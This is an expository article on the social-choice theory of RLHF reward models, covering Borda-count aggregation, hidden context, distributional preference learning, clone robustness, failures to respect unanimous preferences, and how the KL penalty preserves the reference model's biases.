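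The older literature also explains how the fit fills in the individual win rates once the averages are fixed. Many tables of win rates share the same averages, as the two populations above do. Entropy measures how uncertain the outcomes are, and *To stay discovered* (2018) gives an argument, taken from a 1988 paper by Harry Joe, that of the tables that share the same averages, the one with the highest entropy always has Bradley–Terry form. In the example, the fit keeps the three averages and otherwise assumes as little as possible about who beats whom. It lowers the unanimous preference for Y over Z to 82% and turns the 60% majority for X over Y into a minority.

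### When the ranking matches average utility

The Borda count is a reasonable way to pool judgements, but many people would expect a method that "maximises reward" to favour the responses with the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out when the two rankings agree.

A response $a$ has average utility $\bar{u}(a)$, and in a particular judgement its utility deviates from that average by $\epsilon(a) = u(a,z) - \bar{u}(a)$. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the deviations are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response. A further mild condition rules out distributions where a small lead in average utility never changes anyone's choice. If $a$ has a higher average utility than $b$, then $a$ beats $b$ more than half the time, because the deviations are equally likely to favour either. Against any third response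 $c$, $a$ does at least as well as $b$, because both have the same distribution of deviations and $a$ has the higher average. So $a$ has the higher Borda count. Independent Gaussian noise with the same variance on every judgement meets these conditions.

Differences in values often don't meet this condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a small nuisance, with a utility of −1, while for the other 20% its utility is 20. Including the information has an average utility of 3.2, compared with 0 for leaving it out. But the response without it wins 80% of the comparisons, so that response gets the higher reward. Users' deviations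 from the average utility are far larger for the response with the grant information than for the one without it.

It would be natural to blame this on majority rule, since the majority prefers the response with the lower average utility. But the two rankings can differ even when the majority is right about every pair. The example in the paper is a close relative of X, Y and Z, with utilities attached:

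| Share of raters | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

X beats Y 60% of the time and Z 60% of the time, and Y beats Z 90% of the time, so in every pair most raters choose the response with the higher average utility. But the average win rates are 60% for X, 65% for Y and 25% for Z, so the reward model ranks Y first, even though X has more than twice Y's average utility and wins both head-to-head contests.

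A formula in the same paper shows where the information about utilities goes:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big]$$

$F_z(v)$ is the share of responses that a rater with hidden context $z$ values below $v$, counting ties as half. The Borda count therefore replaces each rater's utility for a response with its percentile among all responses, then averages the percentiles across raters. Without the conversion to percentiles, the result would be average utility.

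Percentiles compress extreme values. If a rater's utilities follow a bell curve, moving a response from the middle to one standard deviation above it raises its percentile by 34 points. The next standard deviation adds about 14 points and the one after that only 2. The 60% of raters who value X at 10 contribute as much to its Borda count as they would if they valued it at 3.1, since X would be their favourite either way. Each rater's percentiles also run from 0 to 1 however much they care, so a rater who finds all the responses nearly equal has as much influence as one for whom a great deal depends on the answer.

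In the college example, this harms the students who most need the information. But Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous in other settings.

If raters reported their utilities as numbers on a common scale, an ordinary least-squares fit would recover the average utility of every response, whatever the hidden context. But Shirali and colleagues also proved that comparisons alone don't determine even the ranking of responses by average utility.

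### Properties inherited from the voting rule

The economist Eric Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, defends the Borda count against the charge that it ignores how strongly people feel. Arrow's condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires a society's choice between two candidates to depend only on how each voter orders those two. Maskin argues that this is too strict because it prevents a voting rule from responding to the intensity of preferences. He relaxes the condition just enough to allow this, and shows that only the Borda count satisfies the relaxed version together with several other standard conditions. Stanford describes a similar relaxation, in which the choice may also depend on how many other candidates each voter ranks between the two.

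Both descriptions are accurate. Borda count reflects how strongly a rater prefers one response to another only through the number of responses the rater places between them. The minority in the X, Y, Z example had more influence per person because they ranked Z between Y and X. This number is a reasonable proxy for strength of preference if the responses are spread evenly over the range of quality, but a poor one if Z is only a reworded version of Y.

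Halpern and colleagues say that, in practice, a response everybody finds decent tends to beat one that some people love and others hate. They relate this to a classic criticism of Borda count, that it favours bland candidates over distinctive ones. A divisive response can still win if enough raters favour it. In the example, X would overtake Y if its share of the raters rose from 60% to 70%.

Borda elections are also open to tactical voting. In the example, raters who favour X could help it by claiming to prefer Z to Y. If more than a third of them did so, Y's average win rate would fall below 0.6 and X would get the highest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude from voting theory that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the model, but they did not test whether raters do this. A contractor who sees random pairs and doesn't know how others vote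 would find tactical voting difficult, but an organised group of users giving feedback on a public chatbot might not.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda is the only scoring rule that any method of fitting the same data could implement. A scoring rule gives each response points according to its place in each rater's ranking, and Borda is the only one (apart from rescaled versions) whose result depends on the pairwise shares alone. Suppose two raters rank three responses b, a, c and c, a, b. Every pair splits evenly. If they instead rank them a, b, c and c, b, a, every pair still splits evenly, but the response in the middle of both rankings is now b instead of a. A rule that gives the middle place more or less than the average of the top and bottom places would rank the responses differently in the two cases, but the pairwise shares are the same in both.

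Rules based on head-to-head majorities can also work from pairwise shares, and developers sometimes apply one without intending to. When several raters judge the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such labels produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, the majority labels would have X beating both Y and Z, and Y beating Z, so X would come first. Whether the model learns to favour X or Y therefore depends on whether developers discard the minority judgements. For InstructGPT, researchers mostly collected one judgement per comparison, so there was no majority to take and their procedure was closer to Borda.

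### Testing the theorem on a known utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the theory in a setting where they knew the true utilities. The responses were numbers $a$ between 0 and 1, and the hidden context $z$ was 0 or 1 with equal probability. For responses below 0.8, the utility was $a$. For responses of 0.8 or above, it was $2a$ if $z$ was 1 and 0 if $z$ was 0. The average utility is therefore $a$ for every response, and the response with the highest average utility is 1.

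The Borda count instead rises steadily to 0.9 just below the threshold, then drops to 0.45. A response in the upper region beats every response in the lower region when $z$ is 1 and loses to nearly all of them when $z$ is 0, so its win rate against each of them is 50% however large its potential benefit. The response at 1 has a Borda count of 0.55, the same as the response at 0.45.

The researchers trained a neural network on comparisons from this setting. Its scores closely matched the Borda count and differed from the average utility. Hadfield-Menell (2023) pointed out in *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about the work, that the learned curve peaks just before the region where the hidden context begins to matter. An agent trained on these scores would therefore settle just below 0.8. This is good evidence that the theorem also describes networks trained in practice, at least when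 the problem has one dimension and data are plentiful.

### Reward models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness

Their second study used language models and the HH-RLHF data set. Each item is a conversation between a person and an AI assistant, with two candidates for the assistant's final reply. Raters had labelled half the comparisons for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness.

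The researchers first used the original labels, but found that a reward model could tell from the type of prompt which criterion to apply. Most prompts in the helpfulness half were ordinary requests, while people had written most of those in the harmlessness half to provoke harmful behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt no longer revealed which one applied. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original rater, the two agreed 63% of the time, similar to the agreement the data set's creators reported between themselves and their raters.

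They then fine-tuned three reward models from Llama 2, an open-weight language model with 7 billion parameters. One was trained on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels and one on both. They tested these on responses by ChatGPT and Claude to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. They kept the prompts where one of the two models had refused or answered safely and the other had complied, which gave 187 pairs of responses. The "jailbreak rate" is the share of these pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with human raters about which of two responses to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

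| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness nearly always preferred the safe response, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful response slightly more than half the time, since complying with a request usually looks more helpful than refusing it. The model trained on both kept most of the ability to judge helpfulness but still preferred the harmful response in a quarter of the pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that pooling two conflicting criteria in one reward is one cause of jailbreaks.

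The experiment supports that conclusion for reward models, but the researchers did not train a chatbot with these rewards. It also doesn't specifically test the Borda theorem, because a reward that averaged the utilities of the two criteria would probably also land between the two extremes. The synthetic test is better evidence for Borda. The relabelling made the conflict stronger than it was in the original data, where the criterion was mostly clear from the prompts. The models date from 2023, so the percentages are not estimates for current systems.

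### Distributional preference learning

The same paper proposes a reward model that can detect hidden context. Distributional preference learning (DPL) gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. The simpler version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and treats a comparison as a contest between two random draws from bell curves. If raters prefer a to b, the loss is

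$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian counterpart of the logistic function. The categorical version divides the range of utility into ten evenly spaced values and predicts a probability for each, so it can represent a response that some raters value highly and others not at all. Apart from the extra outputs and the change of loss, training works as before.

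The spread in these predictions is meant to represent disagreement rather than a shortage of data, so it should remain even with unlimited comparisons. A large standard deviation can fit a response that wins about half its comparisons against both strong and weak opponents, which a single score can't do. In the synthetic test, responses above 0.8 had this pattern, and both versions of DPL correctly gave them a high variance.

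To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole data set, the researchers used a version of $r^2$, the statistic that measures how much variation a regression explains:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]}$$

A value near 1 means that the text of the response explains nearly all the variation in utility, and a low value means that much of the variation comes from something missing from the model's input. On HH-RLHF, the mean-and-variance version had an $r^2$ of 0.89 when trained on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the pooled data. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions gave their lowest value on the pooled data, so they detected the conflict without access to the criterion behind each label. But the categorical figure for harmlessness alone equals the mean-and-variance figure for the pooled data,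 so values are only informative when compared within one version.

DPL can also change which response ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a risk-averse rule that ranks responses by the 1st percentile of their predicted utility, which for a normal distribution is the mean minus about 2.3 standard deviations. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Ranking by the mean puts the harmful answer first, but its 1st percentile is −1.3 and the refusal's is −0.2, so the risk-averse rule puts the refusal first. The paper shows the same reversal for a prompt that asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign.

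| Reward model trained on both kinds of label | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When responses were ranked by their mean scores, both DPL models ranked the harmful response higher more often than the standard reward model did, so the improvement comes entirely from the risk-averse rule. Under that rule, the mean-and-variance model favoured the harmful response in 9 fewer of the 187 pairs than the standard model. The categorical model did so in 22 fewer, but was two percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness.

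The rule works here because the contested responses are harmful, but it penalises contested responses of any kind. In the college example, information about the Pell Grant is worth −1 to most users and 20 to the rest, so its 1st-percentile value is −1, lower than the 0 for leaving it out. Risk aversion would therefore reinforce the choice to leave it out, which harms low-income students. Knowing that raters disagree about a response does not determine which raters the model should follow.

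Detection is a more modest aim, and Hadfield-Menell called it the method's main use. High variance is a reason to examine the data more closely, and perhaps to record more context and give it to the reward model. The paper leaves open when DPL accurately estimates the distribution of utilities. The loss treats the two draws in a comparison as independent, although a single rater judges both responses and may favour or dislike both for the same reason.

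Later work also predicts distributions, but suggests that a bell curve often doesn't fit how raters disagree. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) extends the mean-and-variance approach, which Zhang and colleagues had also used, and tests it on four data sets with several labels for each pair. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that raters' scores often form separate clusters instead of scattering around a mean. Its reward model can predict distributions with several peaks, and did so more often for responses on which people disagreed strongly.

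## How the compared responses and the reward network change the ranking

The simplest form of the Borda theorem assumes that raters judge every pair of responses equally often and that each response's score can be set independently. Real training runs meet neither condition, because developers show raters whatever responses their models produce, and a single network scores all of them with the same parameters.

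### How sampling changes the ranking

Suppose developers draw both responses in each pair independently from a comparison distribution $D$. The proof still works if each opponent counts in proportion to its share of the samples, so the fitted reward ranks responses by

$$\mathrm{Borda}(a) = \sum_b D(b)\,P(a \succ b)$$

where a response that meets itself scores one half. The raters determine $P$, but the developers determine $D$.

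In the X, Y, Z example, 60% of raters rank the responses X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. The table shows how the Borda counts change with Z's share of the samples when X and Y are equally common. When all three are equally common, the Borda counts differ slightly from the earlier win rates of 0.6 and 0.7 because those win rates excluded comparisons of a response with itself.

| Share of Z | Borda count of X | Borda count of Y | Ranked first |
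|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.5% | 50.5% | X |
| 20% | 56.0% | 56.0% | Tie |
| 33% | 56.7% | 63.3% | Y |
| 60% | 58.0% | 78.0% | Y |

X beats Y and Z equally often, so its count barely changes as Z becomes more common. Y always beats Z but beats X only 40% of the time, so its count rises. If $q$ is Z's share of the samples, X's count exceeds Y's by $0.1 - 0.5q$, and Y ranks above X once Z's share exceeds 20%. This threshold is the same however the remaining samples are split between X and Y.

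More votes would not change these figures, which already assume unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues likewise stress that DPO's dependence on $D$ remains even if the data cover every response.

For InstructGPT, most of the responses came from earlier versions of the model in training, so the comparison distribution reflected what those versions tended to produce. This distribution can also change between rounds of data collection. Suppose Z makes up a third of the samples in the first round, so Y gets the highest reward. Training then makes Z rarer. If Z's share falls below 20% in the second round, a reward model fitted only to the new comparisons will rank X first, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

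A response ranks above another under any comparison distribution if it beats the other head to head and also does better against every third response. When a single Bradley–Terry model describes the population, the higher-reward response in any pair meets both conditions, so the choice of comparisons can reverse a ranking only when raters disagree in ways that such a model cannot represent.

### How often this matters

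Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a very small change in sampling is enough. Two equally large groups of raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with these utilities:

| Raters | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second half | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If responses 1 and 2 are equally common, raising the share of response 3 from 2% to 4% changes the top choice from response 2 to response 1, with the switch at about 3.7%. Response 2 beats response 1 only 50.2% of the time, so their results against response 3 can decide the order. Response 1 wins 57% of its comparisons with response 3, while response 2 wins 52%.

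The raters' consistency also affects the order. When all three responses are equally common, response 1 ranks first, but halving eta puts response 2 first again. The utilities don't change, so response 2 has the highest average utility in both cases.

The researchers tested whether this happens with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They grouped respondents by political leaning and inferred each group's utilities from how often its members chose each answer. They then looked for the smallest change in the comparison distribution that would swap two answers in the Borda ranking. Changing the distribution altered the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

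In answer to one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When all five answers were equally common in the comparisons, "not too likely" won the Borda count, although each political group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Moving a fifth of the comparison probability from some answers to others changed the Borda winner.

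The survey shows that these reversals don't require contrived utilities. But respondents were describing their own plans and opinions rather than choosing between two chatbot answers, and the researchers had to use a model to infer how strong their preferences were. The researchers also report that the Borda count and average utility gave the same ranking for most questions, possibly because the groups often answered alike.

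### Near-duplicate responses

Adding paraphrases of a response to the pool increases its share and can change which response ranks first. Suppose a pool contains four versions of X, four of Y and one of Z. Z makes up 11% of the pool, so the versions of X rank first. Adding two paraphrases of Z raises its share to 27%, and the versions of Y then rank first.

Voting theorists call such duplicates clones, and have long known that Borda count is sensitive to them. Halpern and colleagues expect the problem to be common with language models, which tend to produce the same few answers in many wordings. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to find.

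*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines a requirement for reward learning that covers approximate clones. If a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two must receive nearly the same score, and adding the new one must barely change any other score. "Close" means a small distance between embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. The paper proves that the standard Bradley–Terry fit fails this requirement, even when it has exact win rates for every pair and a penalty on large scores.

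Their remedy gives each response a weight $w(a)$, equal to the fraction of the space of possible responses that lies closer to $a$ than to any other response in the data. The weighted loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} w(a)\,w(b)\,P(a \succ b)\,\log \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a w(a)\,r(a)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large scores. Suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-duplicate of the last response at (0.9, 1), the new response gets a weight of 0.395 and the original keeps only 0.025. Together they weigh 0.42, not much more than the original did alone, and the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

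The resulting reward ranks responses by a Borda count in which each opponent counts according to its weight. The method therefore replaces the sampled comparison distribution with one spread evenly over the embedding space. If the sampled responses are already spread evenly, the two losses give the same scores. The proof that the weighted fit is robust to clones also assumes that each rater assigns similar utilities to nearby responses.

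Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and imitated three types of rater, who differed in how much they valued mentions of food, art and romance. The researchers then trained neural networks on two data sets, one of which contained extra near-duplicate descriptions. With the standard loss, adding the near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted loss, each topic's average reward stayed roughly the same.

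The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem, and say it does not show how common clones are in practice. Their theory also assumes many votes on every pair, but each description in the experiment appeared in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses into clusters so that each cluster collects more votes.

The weights also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the raters. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only for a given embedding, distance measure and space of possible responses. For example, someone has to decide whether two answers with the same content but different tones count as close. An even spread over the embedding space isn't obviously the right comparison distribution, because it gives a large weight to a strange response far from all the others, even if a model would rarely produce it.

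### The independence objection

A critic of Borda might object to any influence from third responses, duplicates or not, because it violates Arrow's independence condition. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the violation with a variant of their example in which response 3 is worth 2 to everybody. Without response 3, response 2 narrowly leads response 1. Adding it, with all three equally common, puts response 1 ahead by a Borda count of 0.62 to 0.55, although response 3 is nobody's favourite.

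In his 2025 defence of Borda, Maskin replies that the number of candidates a voter ranks between two others is evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other, so a third candidate can be relevant even if it has no chance of winning.

The reply explains why third responses might matter, but in this example they give misleading evidence. Raters in the first group value responses 1, 2 and 3 at 6, 1 and 2, so response 3 falls between the other two. Raters in the second group value them at 3, 9 and 2, so response 3 falls below both. The second group has the stronger preference between responses 1 and 2, because its utilities for them differ by 6 and the first group's differ by 5. Counting the responses that fall between them suggests the opposite.

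Maskin's argument also fits an election better than it fits RLHF. An election has a fixed list of candidates that every voter can see. In RLHF, the number of responses ranked between two others depends on what a model produced and how often. Paraphrases can inflate that number, so the argument gives no reason to accept Borda's sensitivity to clones.

### When one network scores every response

So far each response has had its own score, which guarantees at least that if every rater prefers a to b, a gets the higher reward. Economists call this property Pareto optimality or unanimity. It holds because any rater who prefers b to a third response also prefers a to that response, so a has the higher Borda count.

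*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the guarantee can fail when the reward is a linear function of fixed features, as it is when developers freeze a language model and train only a final layer on top of it. The proof covers the logistic loss and many other convex losses, and assumes that every voter compares every pair.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) simplifies the construction to four responses and two groups of raters, with each group caring about one feature. For example, each response could have one rating for friendliness and one for precision, with 80% of raters always choosing the friendlier response and 20% always choosing the more precise one. The reward must be a weighted sum of the two ratings, and J's score is fixed at zero.

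| Response | Friendliness | Precision | Best-fitting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 20 | 70 | 0 |
| K | 21 | 73 | −0.04 |
| L | 30 | 20 | 0.95 |
| M | 80 | 10 | 1.79 |

K is friendlier and more precise than J, so every rater prefers it, but it gets a lower reward. The best-fitting weights are about +0.0136 per point of friendliness and −0.0163 per point of precision.

Precision gets a negative weight because L and M are friendlier than J and K but far less precise, and most raters prefer them. A linear reward can predict those preferences by rewarding friendliness, penalising precision, or both, and doing both fits the win rates best. K then gains 0.014 for its extra point of friendliness but loses 0.049 for its three extra points of precision.

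Ranking K and J in the wrong order barely raises the loss. The two responses are so similar that their rewards are nearly equal, and the loss on that pair is 0.71, compared with 0.69 for a tie. To rank K above J, the weight on friendliness must be more than three times the penalty on precision. That would worsen the fit on the other five pairs, where the responses differ by up to 63 points on a single feature.

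This example depends on raters disagreeing. If every rater cared only about friendliness, the loss would keep falling as the weight on friendliness grew, and K would end up above J. But when raters disagree about a pair, a large gap in reward produces a large loss for the group that prefers the lower-reward response, which keeps the weights small. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget that goes mostly to long or frequent differences between responses. They also show that an explicit limit on the size of the weights can cause the same failure with only one rater and three responses.

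### Larger networks and better data

A more flexible reward would fit this example easily, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that flexibility alone doesn't remove the problem. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, they construct data in which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference. They prove the same for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, given a suitable bound on parameter size. Two features and three raters are enough in both cases.

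The constructions need more responses as the reward becomes more flexible. A polynomial of degree $d$ takes $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. So for every fixed polynomial degree or network width, there is a data set on which the learned reward reverses a unanimous preference. But for any given data set, a flexible enough reward would recover the Borda ranking and therefore respect unanimous preferences. Modern reward models have billions of parameters, but they also have to score far more responses than their training data contains. The theorems do not establish how often such models reverse a unanimous preference.

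When there are many raters, they rarely all agree on a pair. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of using such principles to guide the comparisons. The failure would then give a lower reward to an answer that is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another.

They also show that, under some further assumptions, the best linear reward does respect unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in all directions equally often. In the example, the pair J and K would then no longer count for less than the other pairs merely because J and K are similar. No real data set meets these conditions exactly, but the result suggests that developers could choose or reweight comparisons to come closer to them. Even when the conditions hold,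 the fitted reward can disagree with a consistent majority ranking.

### Why majority labels give Copeland's rule

When developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, win rates above 50% become 100% and those below 50% become zero. A response's Borda count on these labels is the share of its opponents that it beats by majority, which is the Copeland score. The same proof applies, with majority contests in place of individual votes.

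In the X, Y, Z example, X now ranks first regardless of Z's share of the samples, because a majority prefers X to each of the other two responses. More generally, if the majority preferences form a consistent ranking, the fitted reward gives the same ranking under any comparison distribution that includes all the responses.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. If the three responses are sampled equally often, they tie. If Y makes up 40% of the samples and the others 30% each, X ranks first because it beats the most common response. Majority labels therefore stop the ranking from depending on sampling only when there are no cycles.

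Majority-vote labels also discard the size of each majority. A response that wins 51% of the votes gets the same label as one that wins 99%. If X wins all its labelled comparisons, the loss keeps falling as its score rises, so its final lead depends on the penalty on large scores or on when training stops, rather than on the size of its majorities.

Majority labels also do not guarantee that a linear reward will preserve unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that produces a linear reward from majority preferences alone must reverse a unanimous preference for some populations. Majority labels would correct the ranking of J and K, because all the majority choices in that example follow friendliness.

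### Does ordinary RLHF agree with majorities?

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard practice often already behaves like Copeland's rule, which would help explain why RLHF works well despite violating so many conditions from voting theory. When no more than one person labels each comparison, as is usual, the recorded win rate for a pair is always 0 or 1, as it is with majority labels. The paper shows that the reward model then gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner, if there is one, and follows the majority ranking wherever a consistent one exists.

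The condition fairly describes many data sets, including most of the data for InstructGPT. But "majority" here means a majority of the recorded labels, which is one person's choice when each pair has only one label. A Condorcet winner in this sense is a response that won all its recorded comparisons, and it may not be the response most people prefer.

Suppose a different random rater judges each pair in the X, Y, Z example. X wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Y always beats Z, so it wins both its comparisons whenever it beats X, which happens 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases the labels form a cycle. Y is therefore more likely than X to win both its comparisons in the data, even though X is the population's Condorcet winner.

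When one contractor ranks all the responses to a prompt, as in InstructGPT, the labels cannot form a cycle, and the Condorcet winner in those labels is that contractor's favourite response.

Another assumption in the argument is that each response has its own score. A network that gives similar responses similar scores effectively pools different raters' labels on similar pairs. If 60% of those labels favour one kind of answer, the network will tend to learn a 60% win rate for it, and the ranking moves back toward Borda. The single-label result best describes a network that memorises each judgement, which developers try to prevent.

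For data with several raters per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the majority vote before fitting. This brings the reward closer to the population's majorities, but it takes many raters when the population is closely divided. If 60% of people prefer X to Y, a majority of five random raters will favour X only 68% of the time.

The guarantee about whole rankings also applies only where the majority preferences contain no cycles. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, with just three raters, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Cycles matter less for a prompt with only a handful of responses. If raters largely agree about those responses, Borda and Copeland will usually put the same one first. This may be a simpler reason why RLHF works well on many tasks despite the failures that voting theory predicts.

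## What the KL penalty preserves from the reference model

The second step of RLHF turns the reward model's scores into probabilities for the policy, which samples the responses users see. Because of the KL penalty, those probabilities depend on the reference model as well as on the raters. In the idealised setting, the best policy has an exact formula.

### Deriving the optimal policy

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective for a policy $\pi$ is then

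$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of the reward over beta:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$, and putting that into the objective gives

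$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the formula from the same fact about KL divergence. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives it using calculus and notes that PPO and similar algorithms only approximate this objective.

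The formula is much older than RLHF. Physicists call $\pi^*$ a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. In control theory, according to Dymetman, Todorov showed in 2007 that the best controller has this form when the cost of control is a KL divergence, and Kappen had obtained related results in 2005. Ziebart derived the version with a uniform reference distribution in 2010. Researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered these results.

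### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*) read the formula as Bayes' rule, in which a posterior is proportional to a prior times a likelihood. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ takes the place of the likelihood, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by minimising a KL divergence from it.

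In the Bayesian view, the KL penalty helps define the target policy. Without it, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues also point out that this view separates two kinds of failure. The target may be wrong, for example because the Borda count favours a response with low average utility, or training may fail to reach the target, as PPO did in Ziegler and colleagues' early runs.

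The analogy doesn't fully hold, however, because in ordinary Bayesian inference the prior matters less as data accumulate. Here the size of the update depends on the reward gap and beta, and the reward gap doesn't grow with the number of raters. A seven-to-three split among ten thousand raters moves the policy exactly as far as the same split among ten. Beta determines how far a given split moves the policy, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

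### What survives training

Taking logs of the formula shows how each response's probability changes:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

The log of the ratio between a response's probability under the optimal policy and its probability under the reference model is a linear function of its reward. A response becomes more likely if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z$ and less likely if its reward is lower. This threshold is close to the reference model's average reward when $\beta$ is large, and it rises toward the highest available reward as $\beta$ falls.

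For any two responses $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the responses keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, whatever the value of beta. The reference model's biases therefore persist wherever raters expressed no preference. Suppose that, when asked for a story about a surgeon, the reference model makes the surgeon a man 90% of the time, and raters like stories about male and female surgeons equally. The optimal policy will also make the surgeon a man 90% of the time.

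To reach an even split, stories about women would need a reward lead of $\beta\log 9$, or about $2.2\beta$. Raters would have to prefer them 90% of the time if $\beta$ is 1, but only about 55% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1. A small $\beta$ makes it easy to overcome a bias that raters notice, but it has no effect on a bias they are indifferent to.

The penalty also makes the reference model's mistakes harder to correct, because it applies to any departure from the reference distribution. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a narrower penalty that preserves only the distribution over responses that a checker has verified as correct. In its experiments, this gave a good balance between learning new tasks and keeping old abilities. But it requires a way to check correctness, which isn't available when raters disagree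 about what makes a good answer.

A response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the optimal policy, whatever its reward, because the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward. Exact zeros are rare, since language models give nearly every string some tiny probability. A response that the reference model gives once in a trillion samples could, in theory, make up half of the optimal policy's output if its reward were $27.6\beta$ points higher than that of every other response, which is less than 3 points at a beta of 0.1.

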